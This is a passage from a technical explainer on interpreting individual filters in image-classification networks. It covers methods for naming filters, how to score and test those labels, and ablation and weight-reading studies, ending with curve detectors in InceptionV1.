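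Removing too much of what the images share can make the method choose the wrong name. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat. With *γ* = 1, the method removed most of the animal content that the images shared and chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With *γ* = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to set *γ* in advance.

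The comparison used 200 filters from a ResNet-50, chosen for their high average activation. The first two columns give the filter's mean activation on generated pictures of the label, as a share of its highest activation on any probing image. The last two columns are for the larger list of labels, which includes those proposed with contrastive images.

| Method | Activation, standard list | Activation, larger list | AUC | Correlation |
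|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 31% | 39% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| SemanticLens | 28% | 34% | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Linear Explanations | 31% | 35% | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34% | 41% | 0.92 | 0.23 |

Better candidate labels made more difference than the projection did. The larger list added 7 points to the new method's activation score, while the method's lead over CLIP-Dissect on the same list was only 2 or 3 points. Labels proposed from the top images alone brought that score to 39%. Linear Explanations, which fits labels to the filter's whole range of activations, had the best correlation, so again the method that finds the label that activates the filter most is not the one that best predicts ordinary responses.

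With the standard list, CLIP-Dissect's correlation was 0.21, about six times the figure in the LINE paper. Both papers used SigLIP, but they chose their filters and word lists differently, so correlations can be compared within one of these tables but not between them. Even a correlation of 0.26 corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in activation.

### How the labels go wrong

Scoring labels by how strongly they excite a filter favours narrow labels. For one filter in the scene-trained ResNet-50, LINE's top label was "rapeseed", a crop with yellow flowers, with an AUC of 0.99, and its second was "bee eater", a brightly coloured bird. CLIP-Dissect labelled the same filter "green", with an AUC of 0.94. A filter for yellowish green would explain all three labels, but "rapeseed" scored highest. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's top three concepts with "and", the correlation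 on the ImageNet ResNet-50 rose from 0.08 to 0.11, which suggests that a single concept leaves out part of what the filters respond to.

Oikarinen and Weng found that the descriptions from MILAN, a captioning method, were often too generic, while Zaigrajew and colleagues complain that they are too specific.

These methods tend to name objects, which is a particular problem for filters in early layers. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that CLIP-Dissect sometimes gives a higher-level concept than is warranted. LINE starts from object classes, and its average AUC stays above 0.8 even in the earliest layers tested. The object names could still be wrong, since a generated picture of a bird also contains the colours and textures of its feathers, which may be what the filter detects. For early layers, it makes sense to give CLIP-Dissect a list of only colours, textures and simple shapes.

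Specialised images cause problems at every step. Bouanani and colleagues tried their method on photographs of skin lesions, using 64 units from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activations into many rarely active features. The vision-language models they had used before gave generic, non-medical labels, so they switched to GPT-5.2. They had no suitable image generator, so correlation was their only measure. The top and contrastive images were also so alike (an average similarity of 0.96) that full removal discarded much of the useful information.

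When the only labels were the dataset's eight diagnoses, CLIP-Dissect's correlation was 0.21 and the new method's was 0.12. With GPT-5.2's contrastive labels and *γ* = 0.5, the new method reached 0.25, compared with 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect. For one unit, several methods chose the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken, while the new method chose "longitudinal nail streaks". No dermatologist checked whether such labels are useful, which Bouanani and colleagues say requires experts.

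Each method also inherits the gaps and biases of the models it uses to name filters. LINE gives even a correct concept a low score if the image generator can't draw it. Its pictures of "weighted axis" didn't show the concept properly. The ImageNet starting list has a similar effect. For one feature in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, DEXTER's label was "window" and LINE's was "ipod". Both objects are rectangular, but "iPod" is an ImageNet class and "window" on its own is not. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that this starting list may under-represent demographic minorities. They recommend reporting the whole scoreboard, because a single label can give false confidence.

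### Choosing a method

All these methods work from a filter's activations and need no gradients, so the choice depends mostly on which images are available. CLIP-Dissect and Contrastive Semantic Projection need a large collection of unlabeled photographs like those the network normally processes. Contrastive Semantic Projection also needs photographs that closely resemble the ones that activate the filter but leave it inactive, and a small collection may not have any. LINE is the best option when no such collection exists, because it generates its own images after the first step. Zaigrajew and colleagues used it on DINOv3, a vision transformer whose training images are not public.

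For a whole network, it is more practical to label every filter with CLIP-Dissect first, using a word list that includes the network's own class names, and to keep LINE for the few filters that matter most. LINE takes about six to nine minutes per filter on an A100 or H100 GPU, and generating images takes up 88% of that time. At that rate, a layer with 2,048 filters would take nine to thirteen days on one GPU. When the top images share an obvious background or a second object, it's worth adding contrastive images and comparing the results for *γ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1.

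For medical or satellite images, the first step is to check whether the naming model can describe such images correctly. An engineer can run it on 20 images that an expert has already described and compare the descriptions. If the model's descriptions are wrong, a list of terms written by experts and a CLIP model trained on that kind of image are a better choice than any method that depends on a general-purpose image generator.

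## Testing whether a filter's label is right

The methods in the last two sections return a label for almost any filter, including filters that no short phrase describes well. We can test a label by treating it as a prediction. If the label is "dog", the filter should activate on images with dogs and not on other images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns this idea into a framework that covers the tests in 19 earlier studies.

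### Comparing activations with the label

The test compares two lists of numbers, each with one entry per image. The activation vector *a* holds the filter's activations. The concept vector *c* holds a 1 for each image that contains the concept and a 0 for each image that doesn't. A score measures how well the two lists match. Tests differ in which images they use, whether they compare whole images or single pixels, where the concept vector comes from (people, an existing dataset or another model) and which score they use. Network Dissection, for instance, compares pixels, takes the concept vector from hand-drawn masks and uses intersection over union (IoU) as the score.

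The paper's example is a filter that is active only on pets. The six test images are, in order, a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey, and a flamingo. The filter is active on the first three, so its activation vector is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

| Label | Concept vector | Share of active images that contain the concept | Share of concept images that activate the filter | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
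| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 | 3/6 | 0.5 |

The share of active images that contain the concept is 100% for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't show that a label like "animal" is too broad. The share of concept images that activate the filter is 100% for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it can't show that a label like "dog" or "cat" is too narrow. IoU is perfect only for "pet".

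Describing both shares in plain words is safer than using their usual names, which cause confusion. In the paper, "recall" means the share of active images that contain the concept, because the filter's activity counts as the truth and the label as a guess about it. Many readers would call that share "precision", as Gale and colleagues did when they counted Monarchs among a unit's top images.

A common test is to show people a filter's top images and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only the share of active images that contain the concept, so the crowd workers who judged Network Dissection's labels this way would also have had to accept "animal" as a label for the pet filter.

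The test also leaves out weaker responses. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the images that produce lower activations are often very different from those that produce the highest. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* also reports that labels based on extreme activations miss valuable information, although they are a good approximation for many purposes.

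Pearson's correlation uses the whole range of activations and needs no cut-off between active and inactive:

*r* = mean of (*a* − *ā*)(*c* − *c̄*) / (*σ*(*a*) *σ*(*c*)),

where *ā* and *c̄* are the averages of the two lists and *σ* is the standard deviation. For the invented fur filter and its six images from the first section, the correlation is 0.37 with "dog" and 0.98 with "fur".

### Corrupting the labels to test the score

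A useful score must fall when a correct label gets worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks this with two tests. The missing-labels test starts from the correct concept vector and changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half, which simulates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which simulates a label that is too broad.

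Suppose 100 of 100,000 images contain a filter's concept, and the filter is active on exactly those 100. Every score in the table below is then 1 with the correct labels. The second and third columns show what happens to this invented filter's scores. The last two columns give the paper's results for real units in vision and language models, as the percentage of units whose score fell by more than 0.001.

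| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Real units, labels missing | Real units, labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that contain the concept | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| Share of concept images that activate the filter | 1.00 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
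| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |

Accuracy barely changes because nearly all the images neither contain the concept nor activate the filter, and these always count as correct.

To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ideal ones. Of 18 metrics, only five passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages
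- IoU
- F1, which combines the two shares into one number and is low if either is low
- AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots one of the two shares against the other as the threshold changes

Cosine similarity has a weakness that these tests don't reveal. It is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, so adding the same amount to every activation changes the cosine similarity but not the correlation.

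Even correlation fails if the images are badly chosen. Some studies save effort by taking half their images from the filter's strongest responses and half at random. When the researchers used 25 images of each kind, the correlation fell for only 60% of real units in the extra-labels test. With so many top images, the correlation again mostly measures whether the label fits the top images.

The results were almost identical when the researchers replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, which suggests that the tests are relevant to the mistakes labelling methods make. Many common mistakes are also labels that are too broad or too narrow. For example, "bird" is too broad for a filter that responds only to flying birds, and "dog" is too narrow for a polysemantic filter that responds to dogs and to buses. A score must pass both tests, but passing them doesn't prove that the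 score is reliable.

### Why AUC misleads when a concept is rare

The AUC that INVERT and CoSy use is called "inverse AUC" in the paper, and it fails the missing-labels test. The paper's plain "AUC" swaps the roles of filter and concept, using the concept vector to predict whether the filter is active, and it fails the extra-labels test. Both fail mainly because they handle rare concepts badly.

Suppose a filter is either on or off, and is on for 90% of images that contain the concept and 5% of images that don't. The table compares a rare concept with a common one in a set of 100,000 images.

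| | Rare concept | Common concept |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the concept | 100 | 50,000 |
| Correct detections | 90 | 45,000 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 2,500 |
| Share of active images that contain the concept | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| IoU | 0.018 | 0.86 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 0.85 |

As in the INVERT example, false alarms far outnumber correct detections when the concept is rare. The AUC is the same in both cases because it depends only on the 90% and the 5%, not on how many images each percentage applies to. IoU and correlation both reveal the problem.

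AUC is still a valid test of whether the concept makes a high activation more likely, and an AUC of 0.925 means that it does. But most concepts are rare in a large probing dataset, so a high AUC is weak evidence of what the filter usually responds to.

### Units with a known function

The researchers also tested the scores on units whose correct label is known, such as a classifier's output units. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label, then measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. This measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for random guessing.

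| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| IoU or F1 | 0.81 |
| Share of concept images that activate the unit | 0.80 |
| AUC, as INVERT and CoSy use it | 0.76 |
| Share of active images that contain the concept | 0.67 |

The score equivalent to judging a unit only by its top images did much worse than correlation. Continuous scores did slightly better than scores that first split activations into high and low, probably because splitting discards information and no single threshold suits every unit.

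This test separates good scores from bad ones less sharply than the corrupted labels do. The share of concept images that activate the unit fails the missing-labels test, yet it came within 0.01 of IoU here. Most wrong candidates for an output unit are probably unrelated to the right one, so even a flawed score can rule out "fire engine" for a cat unit. With hidden filters, the harder task is often choosing between "cat", "tabby" and "fur".

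### Why generated images favour narrow labels

Photographs of an unusual concept, such as polka dots, can be hard to find, so the CoSy benchmark compares a filter's activations on generated pictures of the concept with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues explain that CoSy reports both AUC and the mean activation difference, which is the average activation on the generated pictures minus the average on the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. If the average is 6 on the generated pictures and 1 on the controls, and the standard deviation is 1.25, the result is 4.

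The control photographs aren't labelled for the concept. If some of them contain polka dots, CoSy still treats them as images without polka dots, so the concept vector has missing labels. Both of CoSy's scores fail the missing-labels test, so they can't reliably penalise a label for being too narrow.

Suppose the pet filter is either on or off and 3% of the control photographs show pets. If all the generated pictures of "dog" and "pet" activate the filter, both labels get an AUC of 0.985. If only half the generated pictures of "animal" show pets, "animal" gets about 0.74. The benchmark therefore gives the overly broad label a lower score but doesn't distinguish the correct label from the narrow one. With a real filter that responds a little more strongly to dogs than to cats, "dog" would score higher than "pet".

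The results also depend on choices unrelated to the filter. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that CoSy's published evaluation had added the class names of ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scenes, to the word lists of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which raised both methods' scores. They removed these names for their own comparison. The change of image generator that lowered LINE's CoSy score barely changed its correlation on real photographs.

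CoSy is still useful for rejecting a label if the generator can draw the concept. If good pictures of polka dots don't activate the filter, the label "polka dots" is probably wrong. An engineer can also check whether a label is too narrow by generating pictures of similar concepts. If pictures of cats activate a "dog" filter as much as pictures of dogs do, the label needs to be broader.

### Asking people about the whole range of activations

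Human raters are the obvious source for the concept vector, but having three of them label all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set costs about $600 for one filter and one label. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper way to estimate the correlation from a small sample.

A random sample doesn't work well when the concept is rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has about an 84% chance of containing none of them. The method therefore uses importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for the resulting bias. It has three steps.

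1. Have SigLIP estimate whether each image contains the concept.
2. Give each image a probability of selection that rises with the product of its activation and SigLIP's estimate, both measured as distances from their averages. Mix in some purely random selection (20%) so that every image has a chance.
3. Give each chosen image a weight that cancels its extra chance of selection. For example, an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts one tenth as much.

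SigLIP's mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *Beyond Top Activations* reports in its supplement that, with 180 images, the method reduced the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% of the true value for concepts that SigLIP recognises almost perfectly. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the error barely fell, from 27.1% with random sampling to 26.8% with the new method. The method is therefore unlikely to help much with specialised images unless the guiding model can recognise the concepts in them. Choosing images only by how strongly they activate the filter also beats random sampling, and it needs no guiding model.

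The second problem is that raters make mistakes. In a trial with known answers, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23% of the time. If one image in 1,000 contains the concept, a single rater with that error rate would wrongly report it in about 230 of the others. A majority vote of three raters helps, but ignores how rare the concept is. The researchers instead use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the concept is present, given the votes and a starting estimate. These figures follow from the 23% error rate:

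| "Yes" votes out of three | Majority vote | Probability, starting from 5% | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

When a concept is rare, two "yes" votes out of three are more likely to both be wrong than right. The starting estimate can be the same for every image, or it can come from SigLIP, in which case the result combines human and machine judgement.

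Importance sampling reduces the number of images needed about 13-fold, and the treatment of votes reduces the number of ratings per image about 3-fold. Together they cut the cost about 40-fold. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported larger reductions of 30-fold and 5-fold respectively, based on a trial with only five units in which raters were wrong 13% of the time. The newer trial covered ten units, with twice as many images for each.

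### How the labelling methods compare

The researchers used this procedure to compare five methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Three people rated each of 180 images per label, at a total cost of $2,160. The table gives the average correlations. "People only" means the starting estimate was the same for every image.

| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ResNet-50, people and SigLIP | Transformer, people only | Transformer, people and SigLIP |
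|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, probably because it is the only one of the five designed to explain the whole range of activations. However, the version in this study learns its labels from SigLIP's scores, so using SigLIP in the evaluation may favour it. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect on the transformer shrinks from 0.088 to 0.008 when the starting estimate doesn't come from SigLIP. When the evaluation uses only people, its lead over CLIP-Dissect isn't statistically significant for either network.

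MAIA came last in three of the four columns. The researchers suggest that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect produce labels that are too specific because they concentrate on strong activations, and that the quality of their labels varies more from unit to unit. The two methods did sometimes produce the best label for a unit. The study included only later layers. The researchers think methods based on language models may do better on the features of sparse autoencoders, which tend to have one clear meaning.

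The correlations are low for every method. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation. Part of this is unavoidable, because a yes-or-no label can't predict which of two dog pictures will activate a dog filter more. But short labels also leave out a lot. In a separate automated test on the ResNet-50, the correlation for Linear Explanations rose from 0.24 with one concept per unit to 0.38 with a weighted sum of between four and five concepts on average.

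There is some evidence that these correlations measure something useful. The researchers used each method's labels to choose ResNet-50 filters that might recognise classes the network was not trained on. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the chosen filters had an average AUC of 0.79 with Linear Explanations, 0.76 with CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 with INVERT and 0.70 with Describe-and-Dissect. The order was less clear for scenes, where Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were level.

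SigLIP can also replace the raters entirely. On the researchers' validation data, this worked best when fewer than about 100 ratings per label were available. Between 100 and 1,000 ratings, combining people with SigLIP was more accurate, and above 1,000, people alone were best. Crowd workers may undervalue a correct label that takes expertise to recognise, so a medical label needs expert raters.

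### Editing the concept out of an image

A label can fit a filter's activations well even if the filter detects something else that usually accompanies the labelled concept. If steam trains always appear on railway tracks, the label "steam train" will also correlate with a filter that detects tracks. Editing images so that only the train or only the tracks appear can show which one the filter detects.

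Zaigrajew and colleagues tested some of LINE's labels for a ResNet-50 in this way. They used a generative model to remove the labelled object from a photograph without changing the rest of the scene, then measured the filter's activation again. When they removed a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, the activations of the filters with those labels fell almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer also reduced the activation of the "barometer" filter. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often LINE's labels pass the test.

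The generative model sometimes leaves part of the object in place or adds artefacts elsewhere. If the activation doesn't fall, the label may be wrong or the edit may have failed. If it does fall, the artefacts may be responsible. Two control edits help to distinguish these cases, as in this invented example for a "steam train" filter:

| Version of the photograph | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 |
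| Passed through the generative model without removing anything | 7.6 |
| Signal box of similar size removed | 7.2 |
| Steam train removed, tracks kept | 0.4 |

Removing the train reduces the activation by 95%, but removing the signal box reduces it by only 10%, so general damage to the image can't explain the result. If the activation had stayed near 7 without the train, the next step would be to remove the tracks.

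This test can't show that a label is too narrow. Removing a dog also removes an animal, a pet and a patch of fur, so the activation would fall whichever of these the filter detects. Replacing the dog with a cat, a bear or a sheepskin rug is more informative because it shows what else the filter responds to. Neither edit shows what the rest of the network does with the filter's output. Finding that out requires removing the filter itself.

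### A testing protocol

The following protocol combines these checks for a single filter. The images must not include any that helped to produce the label.

1. Set aside a large collection of images like those the network normally processes. Before looking at them, write down the label, one broader label, one narrower label and one plausible rival. For "dog", these could be "animal", "terrier" and "fur".
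2. Run the images through the network and reduce each activation map to one number, in the same way as when producing the label.
3. Choose about 180 images for each label by importance sampling and record their weights. If no suitable guiding model exists, choose them by activation alone, with some at random.
4. Have three people mark which images contain the concept, without seeing the activations. If SigLIP is to replace them, first compare its answers with human answers on a small set of images.
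5. Compute the weighted correlation for each label. For a single label, a sample of this size gives an average error of 20% to 25% of the true correlation, so a difference between 0.20 and 0.22 means nothing.
6. Choose a threshold for "active" and compute the two shares, again with weights.
7. Edit the concept out of about ten images that strongly activate the filter, with control edits, and replace it with similar things in ten more.

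The two shares can help correct a poor label. If many images that activate the filter don't contain the concept, the label is too narrow or covers only one of several patterns. If many images with the concept don't activate the filter, the label is too broad or needs a condition, such as "flying" before "bird". If both shares are low, it is better to discard the label and look again at images from across the filter's range. Any revised label needs to be tested on a fresh set of images.

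## Checking a filter's role by removing it or reading its weights

Ablation tests whether a network uses a filter's output. An engineer fixes the filter's output at a constant value, runs the test images again without retraining the network, and compares its answers with those it gave before. Reading the weights that connect the filter to earlier ones shows how the network computes the filter's activation.

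### Choices in an ablation

The usual constant is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the network. Alternatives include the filter's mean activation over a set of reference images and its activation on a different image. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant that does the least damage, so that the remaining damage comes from losing the filter's information and not from an unsuitable constant.

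In convolutional networks, zero often works well as the replacement value because rectification makes it a common output. Suppose a filter gives 10 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1. Setting its output to 0 changes it on only a tenth of the images, while setting it to 1 changes it on all of them. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that using the mean did more damage than using zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

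Removing a filter can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. If a scene classifier has 365 equally common classes and loses 50 percentage points of accuracy on one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 50/365 ≈ 0.14 points. Accuracy for each class is therefore more informative. It still changes only when a predicted class changes, so it helps to compare the raw class scores as well.

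Removing one filter at a time can miss the importance of filters that do the same job. Suppose a network labels an image "ski resort" when a score exceeds 2, and two snow filters each add 3 to that score. Removing either one leaves a score of 3 and the same label, so each filter looks unimportant. Removing both lowers the score to 0, and the network no longer labels the image "ski resort".

### The filters behind "ski resort"

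Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, labelled the filters of a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, then removed them. For the labels, they used Network Dissection with masks from a segmentation model. The last convolutional layer had detectors for the largest number of object classes, while detectors for parts of objects peaked two layers earlier:

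| Convolutional layer | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| 13th (last) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

They then set each of the last layer's 512 filters to zero in turn and measured how well the network could still tell each scene from all the others. In this test, guessing gives 50%. The four filters whose removal did most harm to "ski resort" had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing or keeping groups of filters gave these results:

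| Filters in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Share of the original lead over guessing | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 100% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | 45% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 11% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 88% | 2.1% |

The other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important filters for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by an average of 3.6%. Bau and colleagues ranked the filters on training images and measured the effect of removing groups on separate images, so a lucky choice of filters can't explain the result.

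This is strong evidence that the network depends on a few filters for each scene, but weaker evidence that the filters' labels are correct. If Network Dissection had given the label "snow" to a filter that detects bright white surfaces, removing that filter would also lower the network's accuracy on "ski resort".

Adversarial examples support the same conclusion without removing any filters. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and filters for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 altered images, the filters whose activity changed most were those that mattered most to the original class and the new one.

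### Whether selective filters matter more

Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had been less encouraging, warning that studying highly selective units, or synthesising images that activate them, may be misleading. They scored each filter's class selectivity from 0 (the same average activation for every class) to 1 (active for only one class), then measured how much removing the filter increased the network's error. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective filters tended to increase the error less (rank correlation −0.428). This relationship came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective filters did no more harm than removing others.

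Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a filter lowers accuracy on particular classes. Removing a bed filter from an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

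Among 365 classes, the largest drop will be above zero by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random combinations of filters, using the same kind of rotation as in the Network Dissection experiment. The largest drops were smaller than for single filters, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

They also tested whether a filter's concept labels predict its role in classification. A simple classifier used each filter's IoU with every concept to predict which class's accuracy would fall most if the filter were removed. It was right for 39% of filters in two networks not used in its training, which is far better than chance with 365 possible classes.

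The measurements in the two papers are compatible, but the papers' conclusions about studying single filters differ. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing one filter barely affects overall accuracy and that the more selective filters matter less to it. The per-class results justify studying single filters, but selectivity alone is a poor guide to which ones matter. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any one class was only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many others were unimportant. Morcos and colleagues also acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow. A good snow detector may be active in many kinds of scene and so have low class selectivity.

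Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective filters. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need to learn it and sometimes perform better without it. That result matters for designing networks, but a trained network may still depend on the selective filters it has.

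### Redundancy and compensation

Channels can be highly redundant. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), removing 70% of the channels at random still left a class probability of 0.83. Starting with the channels most concentrated on one region, a Birman cat's tail, reduced it to 0.61.

Training affects how redundant a network's filters are. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with 50% dropout in its last convolutional layer, the network depended much less on any single filter in that layer and had fewer filters that matched a concept. Single filters in the previous layer became more important to particular classes.

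Removing a component can also change how later parts of the network respond. This effect, called compensation, has been studied mostly in language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that it can make ablation underestimate a component's importance and misidentify what the component did. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar effect in a vision model when whole blocks of layers are removed. It compares removing a block with disturbing the network by the same amount in a way unrelated to what the block computed. The comparison shows that the compensation depends on the block's content and not just on the size of the disturbance.

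### Removing groups of filters

Removing filters in groups reduces the problem of redundancy. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) studied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 224 filters. For each class, they took images the network classified correctly and set the eight filters most selective for that class to zero. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61.7%, whereas zeroing eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points. Zeroing selective filters lowered accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random ones, by 11.2 points with three filters, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight.

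Selectivity therefore predicted damage to particular classes on the same dataset where Morcos and colleagues had found it didn't predict overall damage. But random filters may be nearly inactive on images of the class, so removing them would change little. A fairer control would use filters that are about as active on those images but selective for something else.

Chouman and colleagues also multiplied the selective filters' activations by 30 to 70, which switched the network's answer to the intended class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. Such large activations may never occur in normal use, so this is stronger evidence of how the filters can affect the answer than of how they usually do.

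High activation isn't the best guide to which filters to remove. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, instead estimated how much each filter in a ResNet-50 adds to the winning class's score *y*. A simple version of the calculation is

contribution = *h* × ∂*y*/∂*h*,

where *h* is the activation. If *h* = 5 and the gradient is −0.4, the contribution is −2, so this very active filter counts against the answer. Their standard method adds up the gradient's effect over ten steps, which gives less noisy estimates.

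A sparse autoencoder then found groups of filters that contribute together. Removing 2% of a layer's filters, chosen this way for the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. In tests across ImageNet's classes, eliminating a class took fewer removals when filters were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation.

To check a single labelled filter, an engineer can predict which classes' scores should drop, then remove the filter and compare scores on held-out images before and after. As a control, the engineer can remove several other filters with similar activations on the same images. If removing the labelled filter changes nothing, the engineer can remove all the filters with similar labels together. There is reason to doubt that the network uses the concept in that layer only if this also has no effect, and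 even then compensation could be hiding the effect.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the most thorough study of a small family of filters, combines several kinds of evidence. It examines ten filters in an early layer of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), each of which seemed to respond to curves facing a particular way. These filters suit this kind of study because curves are easy to draw and the filters are only a few layers from the pixels.

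Cammarata first sorted over 800 natural images by hand without seeing the activations of the filter under study. The images came in equal numbers from each band of the filter's activation range. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves facing the right way, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Curves facing more than 45 degrees away gave the most negative values before rectification.

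However, strong activations are rare, and most images sorted as curves appear to activate the filter weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to sorting errors and the rarity of clear curves. Weighted by activation, full and imperfect curves account for 55% of the filter's output. The researchers suggest that the rest comes from sorting errors and from noisy images that activate the filter by mistake.

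Researchers rotated images and plotted each filter's activation against orientation. These plots, called tuning curves, each had a single bell-shaped peak. As one filter's activation fell, the next filter's rose, so together the filters covered nearly all orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to study these filters again.

For tighter control, Cammarata and colleagues used artificial drawings of curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles made of two straight lines produced weaker responses, which grew stronger as the corner became rounder. This counts against the idea that the filters respond to any shape facing the right way. But barely visible changes to a curve sometimes moved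 the activation by several standard deviations, so the filters are less reliable than the smooth tuning curves suggest.

The weights show what produces these responses. Each earlier filter's share of the value before rectification is its activation times its weight. Here is an invented example, simplified to one weight per earlier filter:

| Earlier filter | Activation | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
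| Curve facing the same way | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Line along the edge of the curve | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Curve facing the opposite way | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Constant | | | −2 |
| Total | | | 6 |

Cammarata and colleagues visualised the contributions from earlier filters to one of the real filters and found that the filter responded to curves in the photographs. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so the images alone could have suggested that it detected clocks.

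In a second paper, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced how the network builds curve filters from simpler filters for edges and lines. To test their understanding, they then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, its activations approximated those of the learned filters. The test is demanding because a vague or mistaken account of the mechanism would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

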